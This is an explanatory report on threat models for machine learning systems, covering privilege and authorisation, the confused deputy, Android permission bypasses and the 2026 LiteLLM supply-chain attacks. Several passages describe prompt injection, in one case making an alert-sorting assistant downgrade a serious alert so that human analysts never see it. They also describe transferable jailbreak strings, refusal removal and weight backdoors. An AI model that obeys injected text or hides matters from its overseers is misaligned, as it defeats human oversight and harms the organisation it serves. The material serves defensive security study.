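# Threat models for machine learning systems: which attacks need privileged access

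## Threat models, privilege and the parts of a machine learning system

A machine learning system is software that gets its behaviour largely from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. A spam filter learns from messages marked as spam, and a chatbot learns from a very large body of text. People attack these systems for familiar reasons, such as getting junk mail delivered or copying a product that was expensive to build. Security researchers describe an attack with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. Attacks differ greatly in the access they need. Some require the ability to change the model itself, which a handful of employees may have, while others need only a web browser and break no rule about access.

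### Goal, knowledge and capability

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual threat model for evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a deployed model misclassifies it. The threat model starts with the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any misclassification or a particular one. For example, the author of a malicious program wants a malware detector to classify it as harmless, and gains nothing if the detector flags a harmless program as malicious.

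A threat model must limit the attacker's capability, because an attacker who can do anything always wins. Carlini and colleagues point out that such an attacker could flip bits in the stored model, or change a picture so much that it shows something else. Researchers therefore often write the limit as a formula. The attacker may replace a natural input x with any altered input x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between the two and ε is the budget. With one common choice of D, ε is the most that any single pixel may change. Robustness can then in principle be calculated by finding the permitted x′ on which the model does worst for each example, measuring the error there, and averaging over the examples. Finding the true worst case is usually intractable, so researchers run the best attacks they can devise instead. If those attacks are weak, the defence will seem more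 robust than it is.

Without a threat model, a claim that a system is secure cannot be tested. The defender can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope, or a critic can refute the claim by assuming an attacker who can rewrite the model. Carlini and colleagues describe such claims as either impossible or trivial to refute. A stated threat model limits both the defender and the critic. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size on one measure of distance, an attack that uses a different measure may be interesting, but it does not refute the claim.

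A threat model also distinguishes deliberate attacks from chance failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, but an attacker searches for it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks in models that predict how an environment will behave, similarly cautions that testing only a fixed attack on a fixed defence does not support a claim about an attacker who knows the defence and can keep trying.

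### From training data to connected tools

Building a large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, starts with collecting data, much of it from public websites. Anyone who runs a site or edits a wiki can therefore change a tiny part of the training set without seeing the rest. Staff and contractors handle the private data, which may include customer records and the answers that paid raters write or rank.

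Training is a program that runs over this data and adjusts the weights, which are learned numbers. The weights and the architecture (the layout of the computation) together make up the model. The developer's engineers can read and change the program. Less obviously, the maintainers of the open-source libraries it calls can also change its behaviour, because a new version of a library runs with the same permissions as the training job.

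All this produces a set of files containing the model's weights. If a company keeps the weights to itself, some of its staff can read them and probably fewer can replace them. If it publishes them, anyone can read them and alter their own copy, but this doesn't change the copies other people run unless someone gets them to install the altered version.

Most people use a model only through its public interface, which may be a web page or an application programming interface (API) that lets a customer's own program send inputs and receive outputs. The interface may return only a label such as "spam", a label with a score, or, for some language models, the probabilities of the candidate next words. An attacker can learn more from a score than from a label, so choosing what to return is a security decision, even when it is made without security in mind.

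Many applications also give the model material that the user didn't type. Some look up documents and paste them into the model's input. Agents also run tools, for example to send an email or execute a command, and pass the results back to the model. The application's owner decides which tools an agent has, but whoever writes a web page or an incoming email writes part of what the model reads. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this arrangement, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel.

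The hardware and the network underlie the rest of the system. The data centre's operators can touch them, and other people can sometimes measure them from outside. The scene in front of a sensor is also a point of access. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques that the American non-profit MITRE keeps up to date, describes levels of access that run from full knowledge of a model's internals to the physical place where a system collects its data. For example, someone who can put a sticker on a road sign can change a self-driving car's input. A system's attack surface is all the points where someone outside can feed something into it or read something from it.

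### Where an attacker can stand

The parts of the system suggest six positions.

- A public contributor writes material that the system later takes in, during training or in use: a web page, a wiki edit, an email to someone whose assistant reads the inbox.
- An ordinary user can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can.
- A supplier publishes code, data or a model that the victim chooses to install or train on.
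- An insider has internal access that the owner granted, as an employee or a contractor does.
- An intruder has gained internal access without the owner's consent.
- An observer of hardware or traffic watches timing, power use, memory or the size of messages, and infers something from them. Such leaks outside the intended outputs are side channels.

An attacker can move from one position to another. An intruder who takes over a software maintainer's account can publish through it, and then looks like a supplier to everyone downstream. An attacker's position also doesn't determine what they know, since people who lose access to a system still remember what they learned about it. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes a former contractor who can reach only the public API and has no access to the current weights, but who knows roughly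 how the model is built and which public text it was trained on.

### Privileged access and unauthorised access

Privileged access is access that a system gives only to some people or programs, such as reading unpublished weights or editing private training data. Unauthorised access is access that someone obtains against the owner's rules. Either can occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because the stereotypical hacker, who breaks into a server and takes the files, has both.

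*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a paper on hiding behaviour in a published language model by editing its weights, gives examples of two of the four combinations. The attacker in its threat model can read and overwrite the model's weight file, but cannot see the victim's queries or the model's answers. This attacker could be a malicious maintainer or someone using a compromised publishing account. Both have privileged access, but only the maintainer's is authorised, because the project granted it. Both can make the same edit, and the person who downloads the model may see no difference. They require different defences, because a stronger login stops the account thief but not the maintainer.

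Access is unprivileged and authorised when a customer opens an account, pays the bill and studies the model's answers to find inputs that fool it. The entry *AI Model Inference API Access* in MITRE's catalogue covers this case, in which the attacker uses the interface legitimately both to gather information and to try out the attack. The remaining combination, unprivileged and unauthorised access, is easy to overlook. It occurs, for example, when someone steals an API key, the secret string that identifies a paying customer, and uses it to send queries. The thief has no permission to use the model but can do no more to it than any customer can.

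Someone with authorised access can still use it in an unauthorised way. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which gave computer security much of its vocabulary, Saltzer and Schroeder treated the release or alteration of information as unauthorised whenever it goes against the wishes of the person who controls it. They warned that the culprit may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. By that standard, an employee who is allowed to read a model's weights and takes them to a competitor has caused an unauthorised release, even though the employee's access was authorised and no password check would have stopped it. Customers who break a provider's terms of service are a harder case, because people dispute whether that makes their access unauthorised.

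### Least privilege and the confused deputy

If authorised people can do harm, a system's owner has a reason to limit what each person is permitted to do. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principle of least privilege says that every program and every user should have only the permissions that the job requires. *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the opening part of their paper, gives the reasons. Narrow permissions limit the damage from an accident or error and leave fewer ways for privileged programs to interfere with one another. When someone misuses a permission, investigators also have fewer programs to examine. Their example is the military rule of "need-to-know". The paper's earlier airline example, which shows why users of one system should not all have the same authority, also fits the principle. A reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the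 agent can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline might withhold the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to a manager.

Least privilege limits the permissions of each person or program separately. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a failure that arises between two of them, using what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. The system had a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory.

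The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it open the file for writing, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part of the compiler that wrote debugging output was correct when written, and became dangerous only when somebody added the licence. Checking the file name would not have been a good fix either, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to send output there. He concluded that the fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given request. This is why he called it a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone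 tricks into using its own authority on their behalf.

Least privilege would have saved the billing records, because the compiler needed only one file but had permission for a whole directory. A customer could still have ruined the statistics file by naming it as the place for debugging output, a gap that Hardy mentions in passing. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred what operating-system designers call a capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. This is different from an attacker's capability in a threat model. The company would give the compiler a token for the statistics file, and the customer would give it a token for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing records could not give the compiler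 a token for them.

Language-model agents have brought the problem back. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine an assistant, here the deputy, that sorts security alerts for a company. The attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later looks up, without stealing a password or accessing a server. If the assistant follows the instructions, it may downgrade a serious alert so that no human analyst sees it. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions.

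Hardy's remedy does not carry over easily to language models. The compiler could have kept the customer's file name separate from the company's because they arrived by different routes, but a language model receives everything as one run of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), therefore suggests treating such a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". An owner who accepts that description has a strong reason to apply least privilege and give the agent fewer tools. But MITRE describes agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

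### Attacker capabilities in the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems, such as classifiers, and four for attacks on generative systems, which produce text or images. Three appear on both lists, so there are seven in all. For each one, the table gives an example of someone who could have it without breaking an access rule.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Type of system | Who could hold it within the rules |
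|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change some training examples | Both | The author of a web page that the developer collects |
| Label limit | A restriction: the attacker cannot set the labels on those examples | Predictive | Someone whose examples other people label |
| Source code control | Change the learning algorithm or a library it uses | Predictive | The library's maintainer |
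| Model control | Change the model's weights | Both | Anyone, on their own copy of a published model |
| Testing data control | Alter the inputs that the deployed model receives | Predictive | The sender of an email to a spam filter |
| Query access | Send inputs and read the outputs | Both | Any customer |
| Resource control | Change documents or pages that the model reads in use | Generative | The owner of one of those pages |

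Different attacks need different kinds of access. Data poisoning, which changes a model's behaviour by planting examples in its training data, requires control over training data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An attacker who plants one through the data must control some training examples, to teach the model the trigger, and a later input, to activate it. Model extraction, which recovers a model's parameters or copies its function from its outputs, can work with query access alone.

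Every row has an entry in the last column, even the one for model control, the ability to change a model's weights, which seems to need the most privilege. Vassilev and colleagues give public fine-tuning APIs, through which customers adjust a model with their own examples, and openly available weights as ways to get this capability. Someone who uses either to remove a model's refusals has altered only their own version, which is enough if they want to misuse the model. To harm other people, the attacker must get them to run the altered version.

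The list of seven capabilities omits one position, that of an observer who measures a chip's emissions or the size of encrypted messages. Vassilev and colleagues treat side channels as one technique for model extraction, and cite work that recovered simple neural networks from electromagnetic signals. Saltzer and Schroeder included this attacker in 1975, under traffic analysis.

### White-box and black-box knowledge

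Threat models also differ in what the attacker can see. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of practitioners about the access that outsiders really get. It also distinguishes knowledge, meaning what the attacker can observe, from capability, meaning mainly what the attacker can alter. A white-box attack uses knowledge of the model's weights, while a black-box attack uses only inputs and outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Some definitions of white-box knowledge also include the training data, as Vassilev and colleagues' does.

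With the weights, an attacker can calculate how the model's error responds to a change in each part of the input, and so which small changes do the most damage. A black-box attacker has to find this out by trial, one query at a time, and the provider may notice the queries. The provider is much less likely to notice a white-box attacker, who, as MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* notes, can prepare and check an attack offline.

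An attacker can have white-box knowledge without privileged access. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists open-source models, insider threats and leaked models together as white-box settings. All three give the attacker the same knowledge, but the access differs. Anyone may download an open model, an insider has a privilege the owner granted, and a leaked model is held by people the owner never approved. An open model can also help an attacker against a closed one. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers can use an open-weight model to work out a string of text that makes it comply with harmful requests, and that such strings can transfer to closed systems that offer only an API.

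Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, under which the method may be public and only a key stays secret. They say a good secret is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to work out by querying the system. Model weights are hard to replace. A company can change a password in a minute, but it cannot retrain a large model every time a copy leaks.

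A defence that holds against every white-box attacker also holds against every black-box attacker, but the reverse does not follow. This is because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and more. Test results can still mislead, because some defences only disrupt the calculation that white-box attacks usually rely on. The standard white-box attack then fails, but a patient outsider who sends queries and reads the labels succeeds.

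### Four facts about each attack

Four facts place an attack on both scales, privilege and authorisation, and each of the cases that follow ends with them. The permission needs an entry of its own because it often belongs to someone other than the attacker. For Hardy's compiler the entries read:

- Where the attacker stood: an ordinary user, a customer of the time-sharing service.
- Which permission the attack used: the compiler's licence to write to any file in its home directory.
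- Whether any access rule was broken: none that the system enforced. The customer was free to run the compiler and name an output file, and the operating system checked the compiler's request and allowed it.
- What would have removed that access: separate tokens for the statistics file and the customer's output file, in place of a licence for the whole directory.

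## Phone permissions and the code embedded in apps

The compiler in Hardy's story had authority from two parties and no way to keep the two authorities separate. A phone app is in a similar position because it often contains code from several companies, and the phone gives all of that code the same permissions. On Android, this has let companies collect data that users believed they had withheld, in some cases even though every permission check worked correctly.

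### How Android separates apps

Android runs on a version of Linux, which gives each user an ID and keeps users out of each other's private files. Android instead gives each app its own ID, so one app cannot read another's memory or private files. Apps are supposed to exchange data only through channels that the system provides. Engineers call this a sandbox.

An app starts with little access and gains more through permissions, which the developer lists in the manifest, a file that comes with the app. Android grants some permissions at installation without asking the user, including INTERNET, which lets an app open network connections. It asks the user for more sensitive ones, such as location, when the app first needs them. Each time the app requests protected data, the system checks whether that app holds the matching permission. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the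 permission for network connections.

Android does not check whether an app needs the permissions it requests. *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (Reardon, Feal and colleagues, 2019) points out that developers may request more than their apps need, and that the system relies on users to notice.

Most app developers add libraries, often called SDKs (software development kits), that other companies publish for jobs such as showing advertisements or reporting crashes. A library becomes part of the app and runs under the app's user ID, so Android checks the app's permissions when the library requests the phone's location. If the user has let a weather app read the location, every library inside the app can read it too.

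By design, Android applies least privilege to the app as a whole, so it can't give a weather app's advertising code less access than its forecast code. The user who taps "allow" is probably thinking of the forecast. The developer chose the libraries but may not know what each one does with its access, and an attacker who compromises a library gets the app's permissions.

### Getting data without the permission

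A permission protects data only if apps have no other way to get it. Reardon and colleagues looked for such workarounds in 252,864 versions of 88,113 popular apps from the US Google Play Store. They ran each version for ten minutes on a modified phone while a program tapped and swiped at random, and they recorded what the app sent over the network. They then searched the traffic for identifiers and locations, including encoded copies. If an app had sent data it had no permission to read, they suspected it had bypassed the permission check. They reverse-engineered one example for each combination of data type and destination to work out the method, then searched the other apps for the same code.

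| Data | Permission that guards it | How apps got it anyway | Apps caught doing it | Apps containing the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMEI, a number that identifies the phone | READ_PHONE_STATE | From a file that another app had written | 13 | 159 |
| The phone's MAC address, which identifies its network hardware | ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE | By asking the kernel directly | 42 | 12,408 |
| The Wi-Fi router's MAC address, which can reveal location | ACCESS_WIFI_STATE | From an unprotected system file, or from the router | 5 | 355 |
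| Precise location | ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION | From the location saved in photos | 1 | 1 |

In the IMEI case, the apps contained libraries published by two Chinese companies, Baidu and Salmonads. If an app had permission to read the IMEI, either company's library saved the number in a hidden file on the phone's shared storage, where the same library could read it from inside an app without the permission. Android had correctly allowed the first app to read the IMEI, but it had no control over what the library did with the number afterward. Twenty apps containing Baidu's code lacked the permission, and together they had at least 700 million installations.

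A library from OpenX, an advertising company, first requested the router's address through the official route and read the unprotected file only after being refused. Reardon and colleagues saw little room for an innocent explanation of such code. They were more lenient towards Shutterfly, a photo app that read the locations in its users' pictures, possibly for reasons other than tracking.

The last column overstates the problem, because many apps that contain the code also hold the permission. Of the 12,408 apps containing the Unity game engine's code for reading the phone's MAC address, only 748 lacked the permission. The figure for the router's address is uncertain because it is 5 in the paper's introduction and 355 in its results table. The counts of apps observed getting data without permission are minimums, because the random tapping could not get past login screens and the study covered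 only identifiers and location.

Google paid the researchers a bug bounty and announced fixes for many of the problems in the next version, Android 10. Ordinary apps have been unable to read the IMEI since that release. But the fixes reached only people whose phones could run Android 10. Reardon and colleagues argued that Google should have repaired every version it still supported, as it would for a security flaw.

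### Tracking through the phone's own address

Yandex, a Russian technology company, had been using another channel since February 2017. The 2019 study could hardly have found it, because the study tested each app by itself and the channel needed both an app and a website.

Every networked device has an address for contacting itself, usually 127.0.0.1, known as localhost or the loopback address. One program can listen on a numbered port at that address and receive data from another without the data leaving the device. Some apps use this method to receive the result when a user logs in through a web page. In June 2025, researchers disclosed that Yandex and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had used it to connect people's web browsing with their apps.

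Both companies offer website owners a script for measuring visitors and advertising, called Yandex Metrica and Meta Pixel. Vlummens, Girish and colleagues (2026), in *Bridges to Self*, describe how Meta's version worked by early 2025:

1. The user opened the Facebook or Instagram app and then switched to a browser. The app stayed active in the background and listened on a set of ports.
2. The user visited a site with Meta Pixel. The script created a cookie, a short text that identifies the browser to that one site, and sent it to Meta with the page's address and the visitor's actions, such as putting something in a shopping basket.
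3. The script also sent the cookie to 127.0.0.1. It hid the cookie in a set-up message for WebRTC, the browser technology behind video calls.
4. The app received the cookie and forwarded it to Meta. Meta now had the same cookie from the browser and from an app with a known account, so it could attach the visit to a person.

Yandex's data went in the opposite direction, from the app to the script. When the script contacted the app, the app replied with encrypted identifiers, including the phone's advertising ID, and the script passed the reply to Yandex. The listening code was in AppMetrica, an analytics library that Yandex built into apps such as its maps and browser. The code waited about three days before listening, which is longer than automated tests usually run. Some requests went to yandexmetrica.com, a domain that pointed back to the phone, so they looked like visits to an ordinary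 website.

The apps needed the INTERNET permission, which covered connections to the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, as well as to remote servers. On Android 13 and later, an app that reads the advertising ID must also declare the AD_ID permission. Android grants both at installation, so users saw no prompt. The scripts needed no permission, because the major browsers all let web pages contact the loopback address in some form. Several browser engineers told the researchers that their threat models had not explicitly considered a website and an app working together in this way.

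Clearing cookies, browsing in Incognito mode, resetting the advertising ID and using a VPN (which hides a device's internet address) did not prevent tracking, because the app could supply a lasting identity again. In the researchers' tests, the channel also crossed the barrier between Android's work and personal profiles, which employers use to keep company data separate. Cookie banners gave little protection. When the researchers revisited the affected sites from the EU without accepting cookies, Meta's script still contacted the phone on 75.8% of its sites and Yandex's on 84.4%. From the US, the figures were 78.2% and 83.5%.

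Vlummens and colleagues visited 100,000 popular sites in April 2025 with a crawler that posed as an Android phone. In the crawl from the US, 17,368 sites contacted the loopback address through WebRTC, 99.2% of them because of Meta, and 1,379 did so through ordinary web requests, 95.1% of them because of Yandex. These are low estimates because the crawler visited only front pages. BuiltWith, a service that tracks which technologies websites use, puts Meta Pixel on 5.8 million sites and Yandex Metrica on 3 million, though not every copy necessarily used the channel.

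### What the companies and browser makers did

The researchers reported the tracking to Google's Android and Chrome teams in March 2025. In May, Chrome's engineers announced that they would disable the WebRTC trick that Meta was using. A few weeks later, Meta's script switched to a different WebRTC method on new ports. Both companies stopped the tracking on 3 June 2025, the day the researchers published their findings. PPC Land's *Meta halts covert Android tracking following research disclosure* (2025) reported that Meta had removed almost all the code that sent the cookie.

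At first, the Chrome browser blocked the ports that the two companies had used, and the DuckDuckGo browser added missing Yandex domains to its blocklist. Such measures are easy to evade, particularly for Yandex, whose apps fetched their port numbers from a server and could change them without an app update.

Chrome 142, released in October 2025, introduced a more general remedy. It asks for the user's permission before a website can contact the loopback address or other devices on the local network. This also protects other programs that listen there and accept requests without checking them. Vlummens and colleagues cite earlier flaws in servers for running machine learning models locally and in MCP Inspector, a developer tool from Anthropic. At first, the prompt covered WebRTC, the method Meta had settled on, only if the user turned on an experimental setting. The researchers also found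 that certain internet addresses and local name lookups could bypass the new rules, but they saw no website exploiting them.

### Finer permissions

Google also planned to separate access to the loopback address from the rest of the INTERNET permission in Android 17. The beta documentation on Android Developers, Google's site for programmers, described a permission called USE_LOOPBACK_INTERFACE, which two apps would both have to declare before one could contact the other over loopback. Older apps that held INTERNET would receive it automatically. CommonsWare, in the developer commentary *Random Musings on the Android 17 Beta 1* (2026), presumed that the aim was to stop libraries from communicating with other apps without the knowledge of developers or users.

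The rule no longer appears in Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, the guide to what apps must do on Android 17. The remaining restriction blocks loopback traffic between work and personal profiles. According to Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise* (2026), traffic within one profile is unaffected, so the operating system still lets a browser and an app in the same profile communicate as they did in 2025.

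The planned permission might not have stopped Meta. Android would have granted it at installation, so Meta could have added a line to its manifest without users seeing anything. The browser would have needed the permission too, and browser makers have a reason to request it because some logins depend on the loopback address. The browser would then have decided which websites could reach that address.

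Android 17 adds a prompt for contacting other devices on the local network. One library in the 2019 study, from a company called Peel, requested the home router's MAC address, and the new permission covers that kind of request. But Peel's apps were remote controls, which have an obvious reason to look for nearby devices, and a user who grants access for that reason grants it to every library in the app. According to Android Developers' *Local network permission*, Android skips the prompt if the user has already approved a related permission, such as Bluetooth. Older apps with the INTERNET permission keep their local network access for now.

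A permission prompt does not protect someone who approves every request. Reardon and colleagues cite many studies in which users misunderstood permissions or did not know why an app wanted them. Vlummens and colleagues warn that covering the loopback address and the local network with one permission will confuse users further and make them tired of prompts. Separate permissions would make each prompt more precise, but users would see more of them.

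Even a permission prompt that everyone approves has some value, because it makes the access visible. In September 2024, several web developers noticed strange loopback requests from Meta Pixel and asked about them on Meta's forum, but nobody answered. The complaints ended around the time Meta moved to WebRTC, whose traffic does not appear in Chrome's usual network panel. A permission prompt on thousands of popular websites would have been much harder to miss.

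Android 17 also lets an app avoid asking for access to the whole network. The system can show a list of nearby devices and give the app access only to the one the user picks. This resembles Hardy's token, since choosing the device also grants permission to use it. A user who approves every request therefore gives away much less.

### Separate isolation for libraries

The other main remedy is to run each library in its own sandbox, with its own permissions. An advertising library inside a weather app could then no longer read the phone's location just because the app can. Google built a version of this for advertising libraries, called the SDK Runtime, but in October 2025 announced that it was retiring it along with much of the wider Privacy Sandbox project, citing low adoption.

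Once separated, the app and the library can no longer share memory freely, so the developer has to decide what to pass between them, and each exchange takes extra work. That may be acceptable for an advertisement in a corner of the screen. It suits a crash reporter less well, since it has to examine the app's internal state, and it makes little sense for Unity, which runs the whole game. Users would also have more permissions to approve, often for companies they had never heard of.

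Separating libraries from their host apps also would not stop the libraries from cooperating. If two copies of Baidu's library could still reach the same file, the copy with permission could keep passing data to the other. The 2025 case involved no outside library to isolate, because Meta and Yandex controlled both the apps and the scripts. Restricting access to the loopback address is the better remedy there, and the browser is the best place to do it because it can identify which website is making the request.

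For the 2025 tracking the four facts are:

- Where the attacker stood: a supplier. Meta and Yandex published apps that people installed and scripts that website owners added to their pages.
- Which permission the attack used: INTERNET, and AD_ID where an app read the advertising ID on Android 13 or later. The scripts relied on the browser's open access to 127.0.0.1.
- Whether any access rule was broken: none that Android or the browsers enforced. Vlummens and colleagues argue that both companies breached EU data protection law, and that the method may have violated the app stores' policies.
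- What would have removed that access: a browser that blocked websites from the loopback address by default, over WebRTC as well as ordinary web requests, or an operating system that blocked loopback traffic between apps.

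## The LiteLLM compromises of 2026

Android's sandbox keeps a library out of other apps' private files, but laptops and servers usually have no such barrier between the programs that one person runs. A Python package can generally read whatever the person who installed it can read, including passwords and access keys for other systems. In March and October 2026, attackers used this access to steal credentials from users of LiteLLM, an open-source tool for calling AI models.

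LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call more than 100 language-model APIs in one format. It is also a gateway, a server through which a team sends its requests to manage keys and costs in one place. The gateway stores the team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other providers in a database. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for machine learning developers, points out that an attacker who breaks into one such server gets all of those keys.

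### Installing a package

Python developers share most of their code through the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can open an account and publish. Nobody has to approve a release before it appears. When a developer types "pip install litellm", Python's installer, pip, does three things:

1. It finds the newest version that fits the developer's requirements. If the developer named no version, this is normally the latest release.
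2. It reads the list of other packages that this version needs, called dependencies, then the dependencies of those packages, and so on.
3. It downloads them all and puts their files in a folder where Python looks for code.

Some packages run code during installation, but most come prebuilt, and their code normally runs only when a program imports them. However, each time Python starts, it also reads any .pth file in the folder where packages are installed and executes the lines that begin with "import". Developers use this feature to set up tools. An attacker can use it to run code whenever anyone starts Python on the machine, even for a program that doesn't use the package.

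The operating system gives code the permissions of the user who runs it, regardless of who wrote it. On a developer's laptop, a package can therefore read saved cloud logins and the keys for connecting to servers. On a build server, which automatically tests and packages a company's software, it can read any secret the company has made available to the build.

Indirect dependencies add to the number of people a user has to trust. Someone who installs a framework for AI agents may get LiteLLM with it without noticing. They then rely on LiteLLM's maintainers, the security of the maintainers' accounts and the makers of their build tools. According to CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool*, 2,337 packages on PyPI depended on LiteLLM in March, and 88% of them allowed the compromised versions. Attacks can also arrive through model files and the "skills"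 that people add to AI agents, since some of these can run code.

### March: a poisoned security scanner

The first attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's tool for scanning software for known vulnerabilities. The security company SOCRadar reports that in late February 2026 an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository and obtained a privileged token, which works like a password. Aqua replaced the affected credentials, but not all at once, and a group called TeamPCP used the access that remained. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group published a poisoned version of Trivy on 19 March. The group also hijacked 75 of the 76 version labels for the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub.

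LiteLLM's build server ran Trivy without specifying a version, so it fetched the poisoned version. According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*, the scanner found long-lived credentials for publishing releases in the build's environment variables. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, without changing the project's source code. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces malicious releases of a second package, telnyx, to the same exposure.

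The first malicious version, 1.82.7, stole credentials only if a program imported the infected part of LiteLLM. The attackers released 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later with a .pth file, so installing the package was enough to trigger the theft, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted.

LiteLLM says the two versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, and CryptoSlate reports 46,996 direct downloads in 46 minutes. The security company CloudSEK later estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. But SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) says that CloudSEK reconstructed who was exposed, and that the figures need independent verification. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

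LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. It moved tests and scans into isolated environments and releases into a separate repository. It also adopted Trusted Publishing, under which PyPI gives the release workflow a credential that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent credential to steal. Finally, it began signing its Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

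### October: a key that nobody revoked

The second attack got past all of these measures. LiteLLM's staff reconstructed it two days later, correcting some of their earlier updates. As Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, it began on 27 May, when someone committed a configuration file to one of the company's public GitHub repositories. The file contained the master key to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an internal system where AI agents wrote code and proposed changes to the company's repositories. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and noted that the exposed keys needed to be revoked. But they never revoked the master key, so it still worked for anyone who had copied it.

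The agent platform needed a GitHub token to propose changes. LiteLLM had given it one that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's rights over every repository. GitHub did not require a second login factor when someone used this token, even for sensitive changes.

On 10 October an unidentified attacker entered the platform with the master key and took the owner's token. The attacker then added code to internal repositories so that their build workflows sent out any secrets they could read, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), this took about a minute, and the attacker deleted the records of the runs soon after. The attacker also got into several other internal systems, looking mainly for keys to AI models.

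Eleven days later the attacker targeted the release repository. The attacker first tried to get a change approved through the normal process, but failed because so few accounts could approve changes there. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions, and made the release workflow fetch its code from a lookalike account, "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI".

Normally, an engineer had to start a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, had to approve it. That same week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could publish a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's token anyway, and think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention.

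| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections and redirects the release workflow |
| 11:39 | The workflow publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Infected Docker images follow |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting the records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, of the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff become aware of it |
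| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is trying out stolen Amazon logins |

The malicious package again used a .pth file. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) describes two programs inside it. One collected cloud logins, private keys, browser data and credentials for AI tools, and could extract the provider keys stored in a LiteLLM gateway. The other checked a GitHub page every hour for new instructions, so the attacker could run more code later. Users had to delete the malicious files, install a clean version, and then replace every secret the machine could reach.

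*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is unknown and could be much lower, because build servers often download the same package many times. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

Within about four and a half hours of the release, Wiz saw the attacker testing Amazon logins that the malware had stolen, to find out which AI models each account could run. This fits LLMjacking, in which someone runs AI models on a stolen cloud account and leaves the owner with the bill. LLMjacking was common that month. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine other companies that disclosed security incidents in October, and describes a series of attacks that led to LLMjacking at scale.

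### Who broke a rule, and when

The October attacker acted without authorization from the start. The master key was publicly visible, but LiteLLM had not given the attacker permission to use it or the three GitHub tokens. By the time version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI, the attacker was able to publish packages as a supplier.

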